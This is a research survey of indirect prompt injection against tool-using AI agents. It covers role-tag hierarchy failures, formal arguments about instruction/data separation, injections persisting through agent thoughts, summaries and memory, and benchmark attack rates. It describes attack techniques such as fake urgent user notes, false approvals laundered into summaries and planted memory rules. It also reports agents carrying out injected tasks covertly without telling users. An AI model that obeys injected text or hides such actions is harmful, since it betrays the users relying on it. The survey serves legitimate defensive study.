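| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 75.1% |

The models could follow each rule on its own, but they usually didn't give the system rule priority. Geng and colleagues also tried longer prompts and two other ways of dividing the text between the messages. Averaged over all versions, the models obeyed the system rule between 9.6% and 45.8% of the time. A model that picked a rule at random and always followed it would obey the system rule 50% of the time.

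The models' preferences often mattered more than the role. For example, all six favoured lower-case text over capitals, whichever rule had priority. In the last column, the prompt included labels for the two rules and an explicit statement of which should win, and every model did much better. So these models could rank two instructions when given an explicit order, but the role tags alone had a much weaker effect.

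The experiment has no tool results and only one exchange per conversation, and breaking its formatting rules does no harm. A model that often breaks rules about sentence counts might more reliably follow rules against sending files to strangers. All six models are also old, so their scores are better evidence of how weak the hierarchy was in 2024 than of how current models behave.

The scores also don't show why the models failed. Ye and colleagues studied this using 160 conflicts of the same kind and a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. They measured how strongly the text registered as system text and as user text, and used the ratio to predict when the model would follow the user's instruction. The prediction reached an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.59 for one based on the number of tokens. Perceived role therefore explains some of these failures but leaves many unexplained.

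### Misperceiving a role or disobeying the hierarchy

Suppose the supplier's email asks for the clerk's other invoices, and the agent sends them. The agent may have mistaken the request for one from the clerk, or it may have correctly identified the request as part of an email and acted on it anyway. Clearer role signals might fix the first failure, but they would do little for the second, where the agent gives the email too much authority.

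Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a failure of perception. Some of Edelman and colleagues' results support this. When they asked models who had sent each part of a tool message, the models misattributed every injection that had fooled them and nothing else. However, an attacker could influence the answers. After the researchers added instructions about how to answer such questions, Gemma 4 31B misattributed almost none of the injections and Qwen3.5-27B only a quarter, although the attacks still worked. A model's answer about the source of a text is therefore poor evidence if the text can influence that answer.

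Other results point towards disobedience. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment in which Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 634 turns where Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected this in its hidden states. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took an action that did nothing to avoid it. It can hardly have mistaken the injection for an ordinary request in those cases, although recognising a risk isn't quite the same as identifying who wrote the text.

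Geng and colleagues found something similar in conflicts between system and user rules. A fifth of Llama-3.1-70B's answers mentioned the conflict, and of those, 38% followed the user's rule and 31% followed the system's. Of the GPT-4o answers that mentioned the conflict, under 1% followed the user's rule, but about half followed neither. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the instruction hierarchy, which may explain why its answers followed the user's rule less often.

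Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, give further reason to separate what a model represents from what it does. They wrote 1,440 prompts in which a command was either something to carry out or part of a note to summarise, with or without quotation marks. They then trained probes on the models' hidden states to tell these two roles apart. In the hardest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and role found in the training data. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.92 on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation reached 0.51, so the hidden states contained information about the command's role beyond those features.

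This doesn't contradict the role-probe results, because every command in the test was inside a user message, where the surrounding words made its status clear. A model may understand from those words that a command is only text to summarize, yet still fail to use a tool tag when the tagged email sounds like the user.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether this information affected the choice of a tool. They took pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation, and copied part of the hidden state from one run into the other just before the model chose. This part lay along the direction that separates instructions from data. In Qwen-2.5-7B, copying it at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, although the role was already readable before the later layers. At layers 18 to 22, copying it changed 82–98% of the choices, while copying the rest of the hidden state changed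 only 4–7%.

The experiment shows that a probe can read a signal at a layer where that signal doesn't control the next action. It is weaker evidence that role controls the action at later layers. Both prompts were genuine user requests with the same role, so copying a signal that contained only role should have changed very little. The copied signal evidently also carried information about which tool the user wanted. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt pairs differ in the required tool and don't isolate role.

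Both kinds of failure probably occur, but their proportions in the most capable models are unknown. Ye and colleagues probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The models in Yu's experiments had 1.5 to 9 billion, and the one in Dong's had 8 billion. Role probes require access to hidden states, which the developers of closed models don't give outsiders, so Edelman and colleagues could test those models only through their outputs. A linear probe could also miss information about roles that the model doesn't represent as a direction in its hidden states.

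### The formal arguments

Two papers from 2026 argue that no amount of training can guarantee that a model separates instructions from data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) considers models that put trusted and untrusted text through the same embeddings and layers. It defines the guarantee as requiring that the model's refusals, tool calls and similar decisions depend only on what untrusted text means, so that rewriting the text in another form with the same meaning changes none of them.

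Their argument has three steps. The first concerns how well anyone could recover the source of a piece of text from the model's representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\right)$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two sets of representations, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable. The initial embeddings overlap because a word has the same embedding wherever it appears, but Pant and colleagues assume that the hidden states that determine the model's actions overlap too.

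The second step is that untrusted text must influence those hidden states. An agent couldn't compare the invoice with the order if the invoice had no effect on its decisions. The third is that training covers a finite number of examples, while the same meaning can be paraphrased, translated or encoded in endless ways. Correct behaviour on the examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no method inside the shared model can guarantee the property they want.

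Bhattarai and Vu (2026) reach a similar conclusion more directly in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They assume that trusted and untrusted text arrive in one token stream and that no trusted component outside the model verifies where each part came from. Any learned classifier must then judge the source of the text by its content, some of which the attacker writes. They claim, with a proof sketch but not a full proof, that an attacker can therefore always find text that the classifier takes for a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability".

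Neither argument covers every design. Pant and colleagues exclude models that process the two kinds of text separately, systems in which an outside program authorises actions, and designs such as ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings.

### What the arguments prove

This explanation depends heavily on the assumption that hidden states overlap. Pant and colleagues support it by comparing 300 system prompts with 300 user messages in Llama 3.1 8B. The distance they measured between the two groups rose in the early layers and then declined. But this kind of distance doesn't establish that the groups overlap. The texts also differed in content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role tags.

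Both papers also treat role markers as something an attacker can type, which is true of markers made of ordinary text. But a well-built harness prevents outside text from containing the reserved tokens, so the simple rule that Edelman and colleagues describe would recover every role correctly. In principle, someone could build a model by hand that followed this rule and never mistook a role, even with shared embeddings. Shared embeddings are therefore less of an obstacle than the lack of any assurance that training will produce such a rule and that the model's actions will respect it.

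The last step of Pant and colleagues' proof also doesn't follow from its premises. They show that correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on a new one, then conclude that the model fails on some new input. But a model could behave correctly on every input even if no one could prove it from the examples.

Their property also isn't quite the same as resistance to prompt injection. An agent would satisfy the property perfectly if it obeyed every command in an email, however the sender phrased it. It could also violate the property without ever obeying an email, by refusing to process garbled ones.

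Bhattarai and Vu's claim is safer but easy to satisfy, because a model that samples its output at random gives some tiny probability to almost any continuation, including a harmful one. They say the theorem doesn't mean every deployment will fall to an attack or that trained defences don't help.

So the arguments make a reasonable case against relying on training for a guarantee, but they don't measure how often a model fails. If the total variation distance were 0.9998, the best classifier would be wrong once in 10,000 cases, and the overlap assumption would still hold. In their own small test, Pant and colleagues tried five attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five.

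An average failure rate can still understate the risk, because attackers choose what they send and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learned from the failures could do better.

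## How does an instruction inside a tool result take hold over several steps?

An injected instruction takes hold when the model makes it part of its own plan, and the agent may then carry it out several steps later. Deleting the tool result that contained the instruction may not help by then, because the model has already restated the request in its own words.

### What the loop adds to one hostile document

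Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, first described indirect prompt injection. They tested it on Bing Chat and on small applications they built with mock search, email and memory tools. In the simplest case, a user opens a web page and asks about it in the browser's sidebar chatbot, which then follows instructions hidden in the page. The model usually kept following them for the rest of the conversation. In one test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to find out the user's name, and the chatbot could ask again later if the user didn't answer. The paper demonstrates these attacks on models from early 2023 and doesn't report success rates.

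In that case, the user picked the page, but a ReAct agent chooses what to read, and the user may never see it. For example, the clerk who asks about an invoice may not open the email that the agent opened.

The harness then sends that email to the model again at every later call, so an injected instruction stays in the context unless the harness deletes it. *AgentSys* (2026) calls this persistence. In a 50-call task, the model processes a hostile sentence from the first tool result 49 times. A model that has ignored a request once will often ignore it again, so these aren't 49 independent chances for the attacker. But the situation changes from call to call. A request to forward a file may seem irrelevant while the agent is searching and more plausible when it is about to send an email.

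The agent can also act on what it reads. One of Greshake and colleagues' mock applications could read email, look up contacts and send messages. After it read an email containing an injection, it sent the same injection to people in the user's address book.

### From the email to the action

Suppose the agent in the invoice task can also send email. The supplier's message contains the invoice and a paragraph that asks the assistant to send the clerk's other invoices to an outside address and gives a routine-sounding reason. If the agent complies, the task might continue as follows.

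| Call | New text in the context | Thought | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The email, with the invoice and the request | Fetch the order and compare it; then send the other invoices as requested | Fetch the order |
| 4 | The purchase order | The supplier billed for 60 boxes and the order has 50; the other invoices are still to do | Search the mailbox for invoices |
| 5 | A list of invoices | Send these | Send an email to the outside address |
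| 6 | Confirmation that the email has gone | Everything is done | None; the agent tells the clerk about the 60 and 50 boxes |

The attack succeeds or fails mainly at call 3, even though the model makes the tool call the clerk needs. In its thought there, the model writes "as requested" without identifying who made the request. From call 4 onwards, the context contains the attacker's aim in both a tool result and the model's own reasoning. The clerk still gets a correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything.

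Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this delayed pattern in *AgentSentry*, in which hostile text enters when the agent reads something and takes effect only when it later writes or sends something. They call the resulting difficulty a source-attribution problem. An agent might email the supplier about the ten extra boxes for a good reason or because of an instruction in a document. A harness that checks only the tool call often can't distinguish the two cases.

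The agent could still avoid the harm by finishing without opening the message, leaving the request out of its thought, or reconsidering before it sends anything. Researchers have measured some of these possibilities separately.

### After a thought names the action

The clearest evidence on whether agents reconsider comes from Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking ReAct Agents*. They ran four models in a ReAct loop on 510 injected requests for a harmful action, such as a money transfer. In one version, they also wrote the agent's next thought and included the harmful action in it. In another, the model wrote its own thought, but the injected text asked for something harmless, such as a simple calculation, before making the harmful request.

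| Model | Harmful request alone | Harmless request first | Harmful action written into the thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30.3% | 71.8% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 96.0% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 57.5% | 93.9% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 65.5% | 95.4% |
| Mean | 41.9% | 81.8% | 87.8% |

GPT-4o-mini carried out 9% of the harmful requests when it wrote its own thought and 95% when it was given a thought that already contained the action. Almost all of its resistance therefore came from what it wrote in the thought. Nakash and colleagues conclude that once a thought names an action, the agent "seldom re-evaluates its actions".

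This fits the first and last rows of models much better than the two Llama models, which had already complied with most requests and still refused about a fifth after the researchers supplied the thought. (The paper's text puts every model above 83% in this test, but its own results show both Llama models below 80%.)

Because the researchers wrote the thought, the experiment shows that the thought itself changes the action, but not how often a request in a tool result would get into a thought without their help. The harmless request raised the success rate of every model. When the researchers put only that request into the thought, the average rose further, from 81.8% to 93.0%. An agent that has accepted one task from a tool result seems more likely to accept the next.

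The agents sometimes hesitated, or even objected, but still carried out the harmful action. Nakash and colleagues had a separate model stop the agent whenever a thought sounded reluctant. Depending on the agent's model, this reduced successful attacks by between 7% and 30% when the harmful request came alone. If the separate model caught most of the reluctant thoughts, most successful attacks followed thoughts that showed no reluctance.

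Asking the agent to check its own thoughts barely helped. The average attack success rate fell from 41.9% to about 38%, and for GPT-4o-mini it rose slightly. A separate check of whether the planned action was safe or appropriate reduced the average to about 4%, but it also stopped 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts. The agent's text evidently contained enough information for an outside reader to spot most of the attacks, even though the agent itself went ahead.

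All four models are from 2023 or 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models, which often reason for much longer before they act. But ReAct is designed so that each action depends on earlier thoughts, and a thought that includes the attacker's request influences the next action in the same way as a useful thought does.

### Where in the task the agent meets the text

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tests whether the position of the hostile text matters. Rashidi used 20 office-style scenarios, each with a planned sequence of three tools. In separate runs, he added the same request to the result of the first tool, the second, and so on. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a later tool call. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded much more often when the text came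 early.

| Tool result with the injected text | Successful attacks | Runs that met the text | Compliance among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 1 | 0% |

It would be easy to read the fall from 60% to 20% as a sign that agents resist better once they have started a task. Most of it has a simpler cause. Many agents answered after one tool call and never saw the second result. Rashidi separates the two effects:

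$$\text{success at depth } d = P(\text{meets the text} \mid d) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{meets it}, d)$$

The success rate is the share of agents that reach the result multiplied by the share of those that comply. It is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 at the first result and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 at the second. If agents had complied as readily at the second result as at the first, the success rate would still have fallen to 23%. So about 37 of the 40 percentage points lost are due to agents finishing before they reached the second result.

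Compliance was lower at the third result, where 2 of 7 agents obeyed. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results may give the agent a firmer sense of its task, which then competes with the injected request, but also notes that tasks that reach a third tool may differ from the rest. Neither explanation is needed, because with samples this small, a gap as large as the one between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 would arise by chance fairly often (p ≈ 0.18 on Fisher's exact test).

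The counts in the third column are also approximate. Rashidi inferred from the number of tool calls whether an agent had seen the text, but agents didn't always use the tools in the expected order. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent called the injected tool first. The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are even weaker evidence, because no scenario needed more than three tools.

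All four attacks that succeeded at the second tool result were in tasks that the agent could not finish without that result. In tasks that involved finding and reading a file, the attack worked in 3 of 4 scenarios at the second result and 2 of 4 at the first. The invoice task has the same structure because the agent has to search the mailbox before it can open the message. The supplier's text therefore arrives in the second tool result, and that position would give the clerk little protection.

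For the same reason, Rashidi's suggestion to save effort by cleaning only the first result would be risky. It would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks, but only because the experiment placed the text at each position equally often. An attacker who can write emails but can't alter the mailbox search will put the text in an email.

Other changes in the experiment support the explanation that agents saw the text only if they needed the tool. Allowing three, five or seven turns made almost no difference. Rewording the request at the first position gave success rates from 25% to 75%, although no version differed significantly from the original. With the text set to appear in the first tool result, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a tool in 11 runs and complied in none of them. In the other nine runs it used no tools, so it couldn't have seen the text.

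### How a request loses its source

Once the model has written "then send the other invoices as requested", its own text repeats the request from the supplier's email. If the harness later masks the email as an old observation, the model's sentence remains, but nothing in the context shows where the request came from. That sentence has the assistant's role tag, which in Harmony ranks above a tool result.

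Some harnesses drop the model's reasoning when the user sends a new message. That deletes the request as the model restated it but leaves the email it came from, so the model can pick up the request again. To remove the request completely, the harness has to delete the email, the reasoning and any later text that repeats it.

A summary can hide the source even more thoroughly, because it replaces both the email and the thoughts. Dabirsiaghi (2026) studied this in nine open-source coding agents in *Compaction Laundering*. Five turn the conversation into one string before a model summarises it, and mark each speaker with an ordinary text label that a file or web page can imitate. The other four keep the role tags.

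Dabirsiaghi, who works for the security company Pixee, placed a false approval in a tool result and made it look like a message from the user. Dabirsiaghi then gave each harness's own summary instructions to three models, five times each. In the five harnesses with text labels, 87–100% of the summaries attributed the approval to the user. None did in the four that kept role tags, though those summaries often still mentioned the approval as something the agent had read in a document.

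This suggests that much of the damage comes from how the harness prepares the text. The models had little chance of identifying the source once the harness had reduced it to an imitation label. Without that label, summaries from one of the five harnesses attributed the same words to the user only 6% of the time.

Further summaries didn't correct the mistake. Dabirsiaghi had models summarise a conversation five times in a row, in 54 series, and gave them text labels throughout. A planted claim that was in the first summary was still in the fifth, though it didn't become more prominent or convincing. With one harness's instructions, no summary in any round noted the claim's real origin.

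Dabirsiaghi tested whether a new agent would act on such a summary by planting a rule against changing files in a certain folder, then setting a task that required changing one of them. The agent's plan avoided the file in 92% of runs, compared with 98% when the user had given the rule and 6% when nobody had. An attacker could use such a rule to keep a code-reviewing agent away from a file with a hidden flaw.

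False approval of a suspicious command worked less reliably. The new agent ran the command in all five runs with a short history and in two of five with a long one. Real approval from the user gave the same results, so the agent seems to have been wary of the command rather than the source of the approval. In a test of one complete product, where a single agent read the hostile page, summarised its work and continued, the attack succeeded about half the time. The agent had sometimes written down its doubts about the page, and the summary preserved them. Restating a text in the model's own words can therefore preserve a warning as well as a request.

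A harness normally still has the user's real messages, so it can compare them with what the summary attributes to the user. Dabirsiaghi's version of this check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate entries. It is much harder to follow a claim by its meaning after the model has reworded it or combined it with other information. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agents, lists this as an open problem.

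### False statements that contain no instruction

The supplier's email can mislead the agent without asking it to do anything. Suppose the email falsely says that the clerk's company raised the order to 60 boxes by phone. The agent may write in a thought that "the order was changed to 60 boxes" and tell the clerk that the invoice matches.

*AgentSys* distinguishes text that changes which tools an agent uses from text that corrupts the information it relies on. The false phone call is the second kind. A filter that looks for instructions would miss it because it contains none. The model may correctly attribute the sentence to the supplier rather than the clerk and still treat it as true.

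However, the thought left out the source of the claim. "The supplier says the order was changed" would have prompted the clerk to check, but "the order was changed" reads as an established fact. Every later step that builds on it will also lack the source.

Models add unsupported statements to summaries even without an attack. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) analysed 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote during tasks in simulated apps. They used another model to judge whether each entry had a source in a tool result or in the previous summary.

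| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Requests from the user still pending | 86.1% |

Min and Chen describe these shares as upper bounds because the judging model was strict. The shares also include plans that are sensible but have no source, so a high share doesn't mean that most to-dos were wrong, though some were. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for, but the summary recorded the task as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found.

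The researchers then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and 3 contradicted a tool result. The entries may not have caused all the failures, since an agent with the full history might have misread the task in the same way. Still, deleting unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2 to 9 percentage points across two benchmarks and two models.

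Unlike Dabirsiaghi's planted claims, most of these errors didn't last. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, but the model kept writing new ones, so each summary contained about four. The planted claims probably lasted longer because a summary is supposed to preserve standing instructions from the user, whereas to-dos go out of date.

Min and Chen's filter wouldn't remove the supplier's false statement, because the filter only checks whether a claim has a source, and this one came from an email that a tool returned. The clerk also needs to know who made the claim and whether that person can be believed.

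### Rules that survive into another session

Many agents can save notes and preferences for later conversations, and these can bring back an injection. Greshake and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a mock chat application that saved part of the hostile text in its memory. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the previous conversation from memory. It then started following the injected text again.

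*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers let the agent read the note, deleted the note, started a new session and asked for an ordinary summary. If the agent had stored the planted rule, it followed the rule in 59–76% of cases, depending on the system and model. On average, in 56% of these runs, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no other sign of trouble.

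These rates exclude runs in which the agent hadn't stored the rule. The task in the earlier session also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the researchers retried once if it didn't save one. These choices make the attack look more effective than it would be against an agent that only comes across a hostile note.

A smaller test avoids some of these problems. The researchers showed Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, a web page once and carried only its saved memory into the next session. Claude Code stored the planted preference in 60% of runs when the page contained it as text, and it later favoured the attacker's product in 42.5% of all runs, compared with 2.5% when the page was clean.

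Agents followed stored rules only slightly less often after unrelated work. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Code four unrelated work sessions between the hostile text and the test. Among agents that had stored the rule at the start, the share that followed it fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini.

The user may notice the wrong company name and tell the agent to stop using it. That correction enters the current context but doesn't necessarily change the stored rule. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) defines a test for this problem. Under that test, an agent relapses if it accepts a correction but later returns to the planted behaviour because it has retrieved the same memory. Unless someone deletes or rewrites the stored entry, the user may have to correct the same mistake in every new session.

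## How often are current agents diverted by text they read?

How often injected instructions divert current agents varies with the model, its tools, the attacker's wording, the number of attempts and whether the agent reads the text. In one 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored all 50 injected instructions placed in a local file but obeyed all 15 that arrived through group chats.

### What the percentage counts

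An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, but researchers count both differently. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to book one.

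GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt carried out 23.6% of the attacks, or 47.0% when they included a stock instruction to disregard earlier ones. Adding the same instruction lowered Claude 2's rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, so wording that strengthens an attack on one model may weaken it on another. A version of GPT-4 trained to call tools complied in about 7% of cases with or without the added instruction.

Some attacks had two steps, first looking up private data and then sending it to the attacker. The ReAct-prompted GPT-4 took the first step in 32.7% of these cases, and when it did, it took the second 97.7% of the time.

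These figures are historical, and two choices in the method raise them. Every case starts with the hostile text already in the context, whereas many of the agents in Rashidi's study of injection depth finished without reading any hostile text. Zhan and colleagues also excluded invalid outputs, such as replies that broke the ReAct format, instead of counting them as failed attacks.

### AgentDojo's two scores

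*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires the agent to choose its own tool calls while completing a real task. The benchmark simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gave 629 cases. The hostile text is placed where an outsider could plausibly have written it, in material the agent must read to complete the user's task.

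Each environment stores a state, such as the contents of an inbox. After a run, one short program checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks whether it did what the attacker asked. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection might fool the judge as well.

They report three figures:

- the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack
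- the share of attacked cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects
- the share of attacked cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal

If the invoice agent reported the ten extra boxes but also forwarded the clerk's documents, the attack would count as successful and the run would fail on the second measure.

It matters whether the agent completes the user's task, because an agent that refused to open any email would resist every attack but be useless. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models accepted the attacker's task but lacked the skill to complete it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that researchers can check whether an agent has that skill by giving it the attacker's task as an ordinary user request.

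An average success rate can hide large differences between attacks. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the tools return. One travel attack, which required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details, never succeeded. GPT-4o often did only one of the two, which counts as a failure.

The mix of cases has also changed since 2024. The office suite accounts for 59% of the 949 pairs in the current version, up from 38%, so the same agent could have a different overall rate on each version.

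### The attacker's wording

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, ran several attacks on the same 949 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out 2.7% of the injected tasks when the text simply stated the request, and 41.8% when the text presented it as an urgent note from the user. The model, tools and tasks were the same in both tests, so a low rate may only reflect a weak attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised an attacker's success rate by about 10 points over the best single wording. Against GPT-4o, knowing the names of the user and the model added only about 2 points, but getting either name wrong roughly halved the success rate. An adaptive attacker, who changes the text after seeing it fail, can correct such mistakes. Testing an agent on a fixed list of attacks therefore doesn't measure how well it would resist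 an adaptive attacker.

### An agent with live accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and handle messages, on a real virtual machine. They gave it working email and chat accounts, a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 cases with each of five models. The attackers' goals included sending out private files, switching off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency.

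| Where the attack arrived (cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Online tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

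The group-chat result is largely due to the harness. OpenClaw gave group members' messages the user's role tag when adding them to the context, and gave tool results a separate tag. A stranger's messages in the group therefore had the same tag as the owner's, so even a model that followed role tags perfectly could have obeyed them.

In the repository attacks, the hostile code ran when the agent imported a package, so the model didn't have to follow any written instruction. These four cases show that the agent would run a stranger's code, but they are too few to estimate how often it would do so.

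Excluding the group chats and repositories leaves 150 cases, in which the hostile text arrived in a tool result. The failure rates in these cases were 18.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.7% (one case) for Opus 4.6, 20.7% for Gemini, 6.0% for Kimi and 18.7% for GLM-5. Group chats accounted for 15 of Opus 4.6's 18 failures overall.

The local-file cases are also hard to judge. The user asked the agent to complete the items in a to-do list, to which the attacker had added text. An agent that completed the extra item was doing roughly what the user had asked, although it should have stopped and checked with the user before disabling a firewall. The user's wording doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the user also told the agent to follow the steps in the online tutorial, and four of the five models obeyed none of the injections there.

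Zhao and colleagues used ten fixed templates for the email, file and tutorial attacks, so an adaptive attacker might have succeeded more often. They judged success partly with GPT-5.3 and partly by checking for real effects such as sent emails. They give no confidence intervals, and a score of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, assuming independent cases.

### Whether the user finds out

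Lee and colleagues call a successful attack overt if the agent's final reply discloses the action the user never requested, and covert if it doesn't. They used GPT-4o to label the replies and checked its labels against those of another model and human reviewers. The table shows their results without added defences for the attack that imitates an urgent note from the user.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded and stayed hidden | Hidden share of successes |
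|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 83% |

At least half of the successes stayed hidden for every model. The hidden share also depends on the attack. Another attack succeeded in 32.1% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B, but nearly all of these successes were disclosed in the reply, and only 2.6% stayed hidden.

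The researchers then examined 2,087 successful runs to see what the agent did after carrying out the injected task. It went straight to its final reply in 71% of the overt cases, but returned to the user's task first in 68% of the covert ones. They attribute this to the order of steps in the loop, because the final reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. If the agent finishes with the user's request, the reply covers that request and omits the injected task.

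This tendency has many exceptions. In the earlier invoice example, the agent emailed the documents last but told the clerk only about the boxes, which would put it among the 32% of covert cases that don't fit the pattern. The four models are older than current flagship models, and the test covers a single request. A user might notice the damage later or see it in an interface that displays the agent's tool calls. Lee and colleagues also designed an attack to stay hidden, and it succeeded covertly in 18–38% of cases, depending on the model.

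### Figures in the system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. The figures below for Anthropic's models come from the company's system cards and related tests. "Safeguards" are protections added around the model.

| Model | Test and conditions | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
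| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test, adaptive attacker, model alone | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks the model encountered |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with improved safeguards | 100 per environment | 1.4% of attacks the model encountered |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
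| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 results from Gray Swan, a security company, and VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 figures. Anthropic published the browser results for Opus 4.5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and 5.

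Most rows in the table can't be ranked against each other. For example, the 8.0% for Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, while the 63% is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared on Gray Swan's general test, and so can the same model with and without safeguards. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that robustness to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use was among the model's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8.

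Changing an agent's tools can affect how often it is diverted more than changing its model does. Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts to divert it in a coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The 0% for Opus 5 is a strong result, but it applies to Anthropic's own browser agent. The same model carried out 29.7% of the injected tasks on AgentDojo when attacked with Edelman and colleagues' unfiltered imitations of a user. Both results can be correct because they measure different attacks on different agents. Neither result applies to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which need separate tests.

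### How small rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.7% for one attempt on Opus 4.5. From that rate, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%, but 99% after 100 attempts, far above the measured 63%.

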